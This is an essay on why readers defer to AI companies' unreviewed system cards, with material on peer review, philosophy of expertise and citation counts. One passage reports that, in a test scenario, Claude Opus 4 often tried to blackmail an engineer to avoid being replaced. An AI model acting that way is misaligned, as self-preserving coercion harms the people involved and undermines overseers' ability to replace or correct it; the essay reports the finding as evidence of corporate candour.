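# Company technical reports and system cards as sources of authority without peer review

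## What system cards and technical reports are

A system card is a report in which a company describes an AI system it is releasing, including the system's capabilities, safety testing, limitations and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. A technical report is a company's own paper on a model's design and test results. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish both kinds of report themselves. The reports usually do not go through peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Researchers, journalists and governments still rely on them, partly because nobody outside the companies has comparable access to the models.

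### A system card from September 2026

The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, a leading frontier lab, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is dated 1 September 2026 and is 212 pages long. The two names refer to the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. The cover gives a title, a date and a web address but names no authors, and the text is written in the first person plural ("we").

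About 30 pages cover the catastrophic risks listed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for handling them. These risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. Another 14 pages cover cyberattack skills, and 31 cover harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent, when it operates software on someone's behalf. The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its makers intend, is the longest part at 49 pages. The section on model welfare (whether the model might have interests that matter morally, and how it fares if so) takes up 27 pages, and benchmark scores take up 40. The description of how Anthropic trained the model is less than a page long.

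Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. It also makes the safety claims, which are statements that a model is safe enough or below a danger threshold. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress had sped up dramatically, probably because of such automation.

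Anthropic relied most on staff experience to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers. Staff had used the model in their daily work before release and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Anthropic also used its own test, CoBench, in which a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and must find the root cause of a fault that engineers later solved. The company thinks a full substitute for its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. To judge whether AI is speeding up progress, Anthropic relies mainly on internal measures, which do not show a sustained doubling in pace that it could attribute to AI. It considers many of these measures sensitive and has left them out of its public documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, contributed a few pages to the card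 and reached a compatible view, which it called preliminary.

An outsider can follow every step of this argument but can inspect very little of the evidence. Someone who accepts the conclusion does so largely because of who reached it. That kind of standing is called epistemic authority.

The system card builds on a longer-running document, the risk report, in which a company argues that the risks of its models are acceptable and gives its evidence. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, while its risk reports follow their own schedule and cover all its models at once. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July, and the September card mostly records how the new model changes that account.

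The judgments in the card are the company's own, and the special approval rules that outsiders have described concern the risk reports. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy required approval of a risk report from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, in one special case. This was when the decision to go ahead rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. A third party had to review the report only if the model was "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and the company had redacted the report heavily. In April 2026, Anthropic widened this by letting the Trust request outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*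 (2026) in force when the September card came out has a section on external review, with rules on selecting the reviewers and on their access.

### Two routes to publication

An ordinary machine learning paper, by contrast, goes through peer review. In a typical year, a team that wants to present at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, submits its manuscript in May with the authors' names removed. The organisers assign several reviewers who have no tie to the team. The reviewers write critiques, the authors respond, and a more senior researcher weighs the exchange before the conference chairs decide. Teams receive the decision in September, and about three in four are rejected. The rest revise their papers and present them in December. At a journal, an editor makes the decision and may require new experiments first, so the process often takes longer.

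Peer review guarantees only that a few competent people with no stake in the paper have read it and could have stopped its publication. It does not certify that a result is true. Reviewers seldom rerun anyone's code, and their verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of what the other had accepted.

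Nobody outside the company has that power over a system card. Staff test successive snapshots of the model during training, and outside testers send in their findings. The company then settles on a risk level, decides whether to launch, and publishes the card with the product. Even the outside contributions differ from a referee's report, which a journal author never gets to edit. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted its summary on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the draft, but METR had final approval of the text for the system card.

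Companies correct these documents themselves, after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. A day later the company removed a quotation from an older model that it had credited to the new one, and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Anthropic made a longer list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it on 9 June. These included corrections to figures labelled with the wrong model's name and to the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a warning, which a good referee would have asked for before publication, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. All three documents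 carry public change logs, which is to the companies' credit.

Outsiders do criticise the cards, sometimes within days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went through the card for the next Claude model section by section two days after its release. It agreed with Anthropic on biological weapons, rejected the company's judgment on automated AI research, and described its calls on new thresholds as "a function of vibes". This is a kind of review, and more detailed than many authors get from a conference. But Mowshowitz is a blogger working from the published text, and Anthropic does not have to respond to him.

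Companies have a fair reason not to wait for peer review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, ten weeks after that model's September card. A four-month conference review of the card would have finished after the successor was announced. This reason is much weaker for risk reports, which do not have to appear on launch day.

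### From model cards to system cards

These documents grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting* at a peer-reviewed conference on fairness in computing. They proposed that a model card accompany every trained model. Its headings, as listed in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, include the model's intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses, and a description of the training and test data. Performance measurements were to account for the group of people affected and the setting.

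Meta introduced system cards in February 2022. Its staff argued that a model rarely works alone. They said the same kind of image classifier may help filter harmful posts in one product and rank ordinary posts in another, so a reader would learn little about either product from a card on the classifier. A system card was meant to show how the whole system turns an input into a result. OpenAI adopted the name that April for a document on the risks of its image generator, DALL·E 2.

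OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. It looked like a conference paper, with an abstract, charts and references, and had a system card attached. It contained almost no information about the model itself. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Citing competition and safety, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. Its GPT-3 paper, three years earlier, had reported the model's size and mix of training data, gone through review at NeurIPS and won a best paper award there. OpenAI did not submit the GPT-4 report to a similar venue, but a group of academics later wrote a peer review of it.

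Meta similarly began to disclose less within months. Its model card for the first LLaMA model, in early 2023, gave each source's share of the training data to the nearest half per cent. That July, Meta described Llama 2's training data only as a "new mix" of publicly available data. NTIA pointed out that readers cannot tell from such gaps whether executives chose to leave something out or had nothing to report about the system.

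Since then the documents have grown much longer, though unevenly. Google's 2023 model card for PaLM 2 took up three pages at the back of a technical report. The card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, by the count in Willison (2026), and its successor's to 212. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page with a change log at the top. For a smaller release, it may issue only a supplement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a reader who wants the full account needs all three documents.

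Most of the extra pages cover tests of behaviour and risk. The longest cards still omit what OpenAI withheld in 2023. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the Fable 5 generation as undisclosed. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to openness, and researchers have built disclosure scores to measure it. California and the European Union now legally require some of this reporting.

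### Preprints came first

Unreviewed papers were common in machine learning before companies began publishing system cards. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it, often on arXiv, a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Machine learning researchers adopted preprints early and widely. The main conferences each have one deadline a year, and a result can be out of date by the time the proceedings appear. Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, in June 2017 and presented it at NeurIPS that December, but others in the field had read it before then. Some standard methods were never published as papers. Researchers have cited RMSProp, a widely used method for training neural networks, thousands of times, and the usual reference is a slide from an online course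 that Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, taught in 2012.

The habit was defensible because readers had another way to check a paper. If it described the method and the data were public, a graduate student could implement the method and see whether it worked. Researchers dropped bad ideas when nobody could reproduce them, whatever a review committee had thought. Replication served much of the purpose of peer review, often better than review itself did.

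A report like the one on GPT-4 looks like a preprint but lacks the details needed to reproduce the work. Outsiders can query the finished product and measure its behavior, which is valuable, but they cannot rebuild it. They also usually cannot examine the versions without safeguards that companies use for many of their tests of dangerous capabilities. Publishing without peer review was already common in this field, but the frontier labs have made it harder for readers to check the claims themselves.

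### Professors and company staff

Over roughly the same years, the people arguing that AI might be dangerous on a grand scale changed. At first, they came mostly from outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been making the argument since the early 2000s, largely online. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Many machine learning researchers were unimpressed. In 2015, Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

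In 2023 researchers with the field's highest honours took over much of the public role. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, began to give similar warnings. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement was a nearly pure case of epistemic authority, because it contained no argument or evidence and drew its force from its more than 350 signatories.

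The change was real but easy to overstate. The arguments had stayed much the same, and Yudkowsky had never lost his audience. Bostrom had academic credentials, though in another discipline, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been raising the alarm since 2014.

Saying that the experts took over settles little, because "expert" fits both the academics and the company employees who signed the statement. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with senior scientists from their companies. Sorting the names by employer barely helps. Hinton was listed as an emeritus professor, weeks after leaving Google, where he had worked for a decade. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had been his doctoral student. Both universities and companies could claim to have gained from the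 statement.

Universities may have gained authority over the general claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while corporate research groups may have gained, or never lost, authority over specific claims about particular models. A professor's name lends weight to the general claim. But the detailed answer to whether one model can help someone build a weapon, or has begun to automate research, usually comes from the company that built it, in a document like the 212-page card. Citation counts alone cannot show whether authority was divided this way, because people cite a company's report for a number that exists nowhere else, whether or not they believe it. Even a report that people believe may lack warranted authority, the kind that readers have good reason to grant.

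## Why readers defer to sources they cannot check

Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed its threshold for automating AI research shows that being cited, being believed and deserving belief are different things. A reporter who writes "according to Anthropic, the model is below the threshold" has cited the system card without endorsing its claim. Mowshowitz discussed the successor's card at length and did not believe the company's judgment on the same question. A firm that gives the model access to its own code may trust Anthropic to have tested it properly, even though nobody there has opened the card. Whether anyone should believe the judgment depends instead on how good Anthropic's evidence is and on what readers can find out about it.

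Readers can have good reasons to trust a source and still believe something false. The first readers of the Claude Mythos Preview system card had no particular reason to doubt a misattributed quotation that Anthropic later removed.

### Good reasons without evidence

Most of what people believe rests on other people's evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig explained when this is reasonable. If person B has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons for it, based on evidence, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too. B's reasons are that A has done the necessary research and knows the subject, which doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. B may rely on a chain of people who vouch for one another, but the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence.

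Hardwig meant this to hold even when B has not done the research, lacks the training to do it, and cannot judge or perhaps even understand A's evidence. He concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who insists on it will usually end up with worse beliefs than the expert's. He thought the alternative was to call a very large share of beliefs in any complex society irrational.

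Scientists also rely on one another for results they cannot check. Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then split into five groups in different places for the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Similarly, probably no single employee could vouch for all of a system card.

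But the physicists came from universities and laboratories in several countries, and one of them expected another group to improve on their measurement within three years. If they had made a serious mistake, it would probably have become known. By contrast, most of the people who know how a number got into a system card work for the company that published it, and rival laboratories cannot repeat the tests that used unreleased versions of the model.

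Hardwig's argument also fits some readers of system cards badly, because it concerns laypeople who lack training. A heart patient does well to defer to a cardiologist because his own reading of the data would be poor. That reason does not apply to a professor of machine learning, who understands the tests and could judge the raw results if the company showed them to her. She can suspend belief, which is what Hardwig recommended to laypeople when the best experts disagree.

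Hardwig also allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He thought these suspicions mattered much less between experts, since peers can test one another's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. But even experts often cannot test the claims in a system card, so they have to decide, as a layperson would, whether to trust the source.

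### Who does the checking

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists commit so little fraud. He found no satisfactory evidence that they are more honest than other people. His explanation was that fellow experts can verify research results and examine them closely, so scientists who are tempted to cheat, as anyone might be, have little chance of getting away with it.

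Merton described four scientific norms that support this deference. Scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them, and share findings as common property rather than keep them secret. They should also do disinterested work for which they answer to their peers, and practise organised scepticism by suspending judgment until they have examined the evidence and the logic. Merton warned that experts abuse their authority when control by qualified peers stops working, and that laypeople often cannot tell a real claim to scientific authority from a false one.

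Merton was too optimistic when he wrote of a "virtual absence of fraud" in science. By 1985 Hardwig was describing the horror that ran through the profession whenever a fraudulent researcher was exposed. Scientists also sometimes consider who made a claim when they judge it, and Hardwig noted that they seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and looks suspicious. The two accounts are compatible if trust depends mainly on the possibility of checking. A chemist can trust a rival's result because another chemist could soon try to reproduce it. Readers of a system card have to trust its results with much less of that protection.

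In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) draw on Merton and Weber to define academic authority as the institutional legitimacy through which universities and scholarly communities claim to produce, evaluate and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. In their view, this authority rests less on individual expertise than on shared practices such as peer review, transparent methods, organised scepticism and professional autonomy. They think AI is eroding it because private firms now build the tools of research and academics cannot fully inspect them. They note that 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry.

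That figure measures who builds models and is weak evidence of whom people believe. The definition is also awkward because it makes independence from commercial power part of academic authority, which means a company can never take that authority over. Universities may have lost academic authority and companies may have gained another kind of standing, but academic authority cannot have passed intact from one to the other. Both authors hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they have an interest in the future of universities, which readers should weigh as they would a company's interest in its products.

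### How consistent peer review is

Peer review is the most formal version of this checking, and the NeurIPS organisers have twice measured its consistency. In 2014, when the conference was still called NIPS, they picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random for two committees to judge separately. Four papers dropped out along the way. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (2015) gives the results for the other 166:

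| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. They agreed much more often on what to reject than on what to accept. Committee 2 accepted 51% of the papers that Committee 1 accepted and 18% of those that Committee 1 rejected. Acceptance by one committee was therefore informative, but it was far from a guarantee of acceptance by the other.

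The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected if decisions were random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The conference was much larger by then, but its decisions had become no more arbitrary. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more random. In some cases one committee spotted a flaw that the other had missed. Reviewers could also state on the review form that they had not carefully checked the details.

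These experiments measured whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two committees can overlook the same error, or disagree about a correct paper because one of them finds it dull. As an example of a plain failure of review, Chesterman and Loy cite a peer-reviewed article, published in a materials science journal in 2024, that began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Its authors had left in a chatbot's reply, and the reviewers had let it through.

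Acceptance at a good venue means that qualified outsiders read the argument and thought it good enough. They may have made the authors tone down a claim or run another test. They did not necessarily see the raw data or run the code. A referee for a system card would start with the same text that Mowshowitz had, and would learn little more unless the company shared its internal files. But the referee could refuse to approve the claim about automated research until Anthropic disclosed the internal measures behind it or stopped relying on them. Such a review is feasible for at least some company reports, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had the paper on its R1 model peer reviewed at *Nature*.

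### What kind of authority a system card has

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person with exceptional qualities, and traditional authority on long-established custom. Under legal authority, people obey an impersonal system of rules, and they obey an official only because of the office and only within its scope. Weber was writing about obeying commands rather than believing claims, so his scheme has to be extended somewhat to apply here. He also warned that the three types rarely occur in pure form.

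A system card comes closest to Weber's legal type of authority. It names no authors, a written policy sets its thresholds, and it would have much the same authority if half the staff behind it had left before it appeared. Weber had companies in mind as well as states. In a passage that New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* reproduces, he calls the private version a "bureaucratic enterprise", with fixed duties and employees who qualify under general rules. The extinction statement of 2023 was closer to charismatic authority, since its force came from signatories such as Hinton. Peer review may owe some of its standing to tradition, which would help explain why it continued despite the results of the two NeurIPS experiments.

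The legal type fits imperfectly, though, because Anthropic writes, applies and revises the policy itself. That makes it less credible than an official whose superiors can hold him to the rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports, which slightly reduces this problem. Readers who defer to the procedure still have to trust the company not to change it when it becomes inconvenient.

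Weber also held that a monopoly's power to dictate terms is not, by itself, authority. People may submit because they see no acceptable alternative, without accepting that the other side has a right to their obedience. Researchers who cite a company's number because nobody else has one are in much the same position. Their citations show that the company controls access to the model.

### Goldman's five tests

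In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Anthropic's judgment on automated research is a good case for testing this list, with Mowshowitz's objection to the equivalent judgment on the next model as the opposing view.

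A novice usually cannot verify the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thought the novice could still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert keeps rebutting the other and gets no rebuttal in return, that is some sign of greater expertise, though a polished manner is not. In this case, readers may have no such exchange to judge, because Anthropic does not have to answer Mowshowitz, and its silence would not show that it had no reply. Readers would have more evidence if the company responded in writing to its main critics and released the measures of research speed that it left out.

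Agreement among experts can be worth much less than it looks, and Goldman used some probability theory to show why. How far an endorsement should move a reader depends on how much likelier it is when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(company endorses | claim true) ÷ P(company endorses | claim false)

If an outside evaluator then agrees, the reader multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(evaluator agrees | company endorses, claim true) ÷ P(evaluator agrees | company endorses, claim false)

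Suppose a company would declare a model safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. The declaration is three times as likely if the model is safe, so a reader who began at 50% confidence that it is safe should move to 75%. If an evaluator agrees with the company 80% of the time whether the company is right or wrong, its agreement adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 75%. If the evaluator agrees 80% of the time when the company is right but only 40% when it is wrong, its agreement is twice as likely when the company is right, and the reader can go up to about 86%. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many there are.

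METR reached a view compatible with Anthropic's. How much support this adds depends on whether METR would have noticed if Anthropic had been wrong. Goldman identified two ways a second expert can be independent enough to count. She can reach the conclusion by a separate route, or she can review the first expert's reasons and look for objections the first expert never considered. Either could apply to METR. The most useful evidence would be a list of what METR was able to examine and past cases in which it told a company that its conclusion was wrong.

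Goldman treats credentials as a summary of expert agreement, because a degree or a professional licence means that other experts have approved of someone's methods and knowledge. The card gives the reader almost no credentials to judge by, since it has no named authors whose records she could look up. A blogger doesn't have many to show either. Anthropic could provide them by naming the people who made each major judgment and giving their qualifications.

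On interests, Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published studies on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is very large, but it is not an exact measure of bias because companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study. Anthropic also had a financial interest, since it was about to sell the model it was judging. Researchers could run the same comparison for AI by counting how often developers and independent groups reach unfavourable conclusions about the same models. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole research community shares, including the temptation to exaggerate findings to attract funding. That could apply to the critics too, since groups that study AI dangers may raise more money when the dangers look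 large.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice can have. A novice cannot now check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can. An expert who has been right about many such things has earned some trust on the next one. Some claims in a system card can be checked in this way. Customers can test a benchmark score soon after release, and if Fable 5.1 really could do the work of a research engineer, some of them would probably notice within months. A record on rare disasters is much harder to build. If a company says that its model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon, and no attack follows, the claim may have been true, or perhaps nobody tried. A good record on benchmarks therefore lends little support to such a safety claim. Anthropic could start a better record by publishing dated predictions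 with each card, such as when a model will reach 85% on CoBench, and scoring them in a later one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that novices who use this method will not reliably move from doubt or unjustified belief to a better-justified judgment. The trial case gives this objection some support, because the test of interests counts against Anthropic, METR's agreement counts in the company's favor by an unknown amount, and the other tests mostly show which information is missing.

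### The argument for deference

There is still a respectable case for believing the company:

1. The company alone has full access to the model, its training and the internal test results.
2. Its staff are competent to run the tests and interpret them.
3. It publishes findings against its own interest, so its reports are more than advertising.
4. Readers therefore have good reason to accept its claims about the model's safety.

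The premise about access is largely true. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the speaker until one looks up and finds that he is wearing a blindfold. Anthropic, unlike that speaker, can see what it describes, and an outsider who disagrees with it is partly guessing. But Anthropic also decides how much everyone else can see. Its exclusive access makes it the best-informed witness but also hard to catch in an error, which is the situation Merton warned about. Even with that access, the company can be mistaken in good faith if its testers fail at elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and training.

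It is also easy to credit these companies with general competence, because they employ many of the field's best researchers and their products work. Merton observed that the public takes working technology as a sign of scientists' integrity, but it is better evidence of their skill at building things. Predicting how people will misuse a model is a different skill, as is judging how close a model comes to replacing a senior scientist. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. This argument hardly applies to reading a benchmark score. It has more force against the judgment on automated research, for which Anthropic relied most on the impressions of its staff. They knew the work better than anyone,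 but they were also judging whether a machine could do their own jobs.

The third premise is plausible. People seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they are true, and courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for such statements. Companies do publish unflattering results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The company had no obvious reason to invent this result.

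But an alarming finding can also help sell the product. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, saying people might use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. Some researchers saw this as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full version that November. Whatever the motive, customers and investors can take a warning that a model is too dangerous to release, or a report that it can find serious flaws in software, as a sign that the model is powerful. Admitting that some figures were mislabelled, or that safeguards failed in testing, does not help sell a model. As with Goldman's ratios, an admission is evidence of candour only to the extent that a candid company would be more likely to make it than one managing its image.

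Readers also see only the admissions that a company chose to make, and a few of these could make the rest of the report seem more credible. Even sincere admissions of bad news give readers only limited reason to believe the good news. When Anthropic says that a model misbehaved in a test, it is usually speaking against its interest, so readers can be fairly confident in the report. But Anthropic benefits if readers believe that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for automating AI research, so that judgment needs separate evidence.

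## Who is cited and who is trusted

Researchers have studied whether people defer to AI companies, as distinct from whether they should, by looking at whose work other researchers cite and whom people say they trust in surveys. AI companies are cited very heavily, but survey respondents report rather little trust in them.

### A count of 9,439 papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared corporate and academic influence. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). To identify work on safety and reliability, the team searched titles and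 abstracts for words such as "alignment" and "risk", then used a language model to discard false matches, which left 1,178 papers.

Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations. Credit for authors at other institutions dropped out, which is why the adjusted totals for all generative AI research are well below 9,439:

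| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **Five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
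| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **Six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The companies wrote 30% of these papers and received 60% of the citations, but their lead in total citations depends on Google. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, had more citations than the top four universities combined. The other four companies together had about 50,400, well short of the universities' total. The companies' lead in citations per paper depends less on Google, since the other four averaged about 90, though Microsoft averaged barely more than the University of Washington.

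A few heavily cited papers can raise an average, so the team also looked at which papers reached the top 1% by citations. After accounting for topic, it estimated that a corporate paper had up to a 9% chance of being in that group, compared with 2% or less for an academic paper.

In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, even though the companies produced fewer safety papers in total (255 after the adjustment, compared with the universities' 438). Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than each of the universities.

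Most of the corporate citations in this field were for research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities led on ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about high-risk uses of AI products. The team searched for eight such subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. Companies had nine papers on medicine and universities had 53. If citations measure authority, companies have much more of it on how to train and test a model than on what happens after a hospital starts using one.

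### Problems with the count

Strauss and colleagues measured the influence of the companies' research papers and research blog posts, but excluded system cards and product announcements. Some of those papers were peer reviewed, and many describe methods that outsiders can try. Researchers may therefore have better reasons to rely on them than on a safety claim in a system card.

The team also collected its data unevenly. Most records came from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, which held no papers from Anthropic. To fill that gap, the team copied the research lists, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It did not do the same for university researchers or for Meta, whose influence it probably underestimated.

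The team noticed that its citation data lacked a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers described using human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, a technique that much of the field then adopted. The paper had about 13,000 citations, and including that paper alone would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

That omission made the companies look less influential than they were, but the choice of universities had the opposite effect. The count compares five of the most important corporate developers with six universities in one country, and leaves out Toronto, Montreal, Oxford and Tsinghua. Academia produced 68% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and industry about 11%, according to Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The companies' 60% of citations is their share within a small, hand-picked group, so it is weak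 evidence of industry's share of the whole field.

Even with better data, a citation is not always a sign of trust. People who cite OpenAI's 2022 paper may only be crediting a technique they used. Someone who exposes a flaw in a company's benchmark has to cite the benchmark, and that citation counts as much as an approving one. Strauss and colleagues did not sort citations by purpose, so they cannot tell which researchers believed a company and which only needed to mention it.

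The researchers' own position deserves the same scrutiny as a company's. They work on the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to give outsiders more access to data, and they conclude that companies should do so. This may have affected which subjects they classed as neglected, though it is no reason to doubt the arithmetic.

### Other counts

Most other studies agree that company papers attract more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also had a slight tendency to cite one another. Corporate money may not be the cause of the extra citations, since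 companies can choose to fund people who are already prominent.

*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier counts with similar results, including one in which papers involving companies also drew more attention online. Teams that mix company and academic researchers seem to do especially well. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,250 papers with public code and found that mixed teams had more success with both their papers and their software.

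In Stanford HAI's AI Index, by contrast, academia produced the most of the 100 most-cited AI publications in every year from 2021 to 2024, while industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This is partly because the index puts papers that companies wrote with universities in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, but the industry category contained only six, so at least one of Google's must have been joint work. The lists also cover all of AI, not just language models, and rely on OpenAlex, which had no Anthropic papers. The newest lists will change as citations build up.

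Results also vary by subject. In research on fairness in language models, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that Google contributed to more papers than any other institution, just ahead of Tsinghua University. But the first author, who usually leads the work, more often came from a university.

Peer-reviewed safety research has grown so quickly that any count of it soon goes out of date. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2020, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The 2025 figure alone is larger than the whole safety collection of Strauss and colleagues, who stopped collecting in March 2025. The two teams defined safety differently, but the older count misses most of the recent growth. Some of the new work comes from universities, and nobody yet knows how often people will cite it.

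Even now, a researcher who looks only at conferences will miss part of AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its latest results often appear as preprints and blog posts. To get a fair sample, they had to gather papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

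### Researchers who changed employers

Many of the researchers cited for their work at companies came from universities. Houssard cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite another study, in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading research institutions moved to companies.

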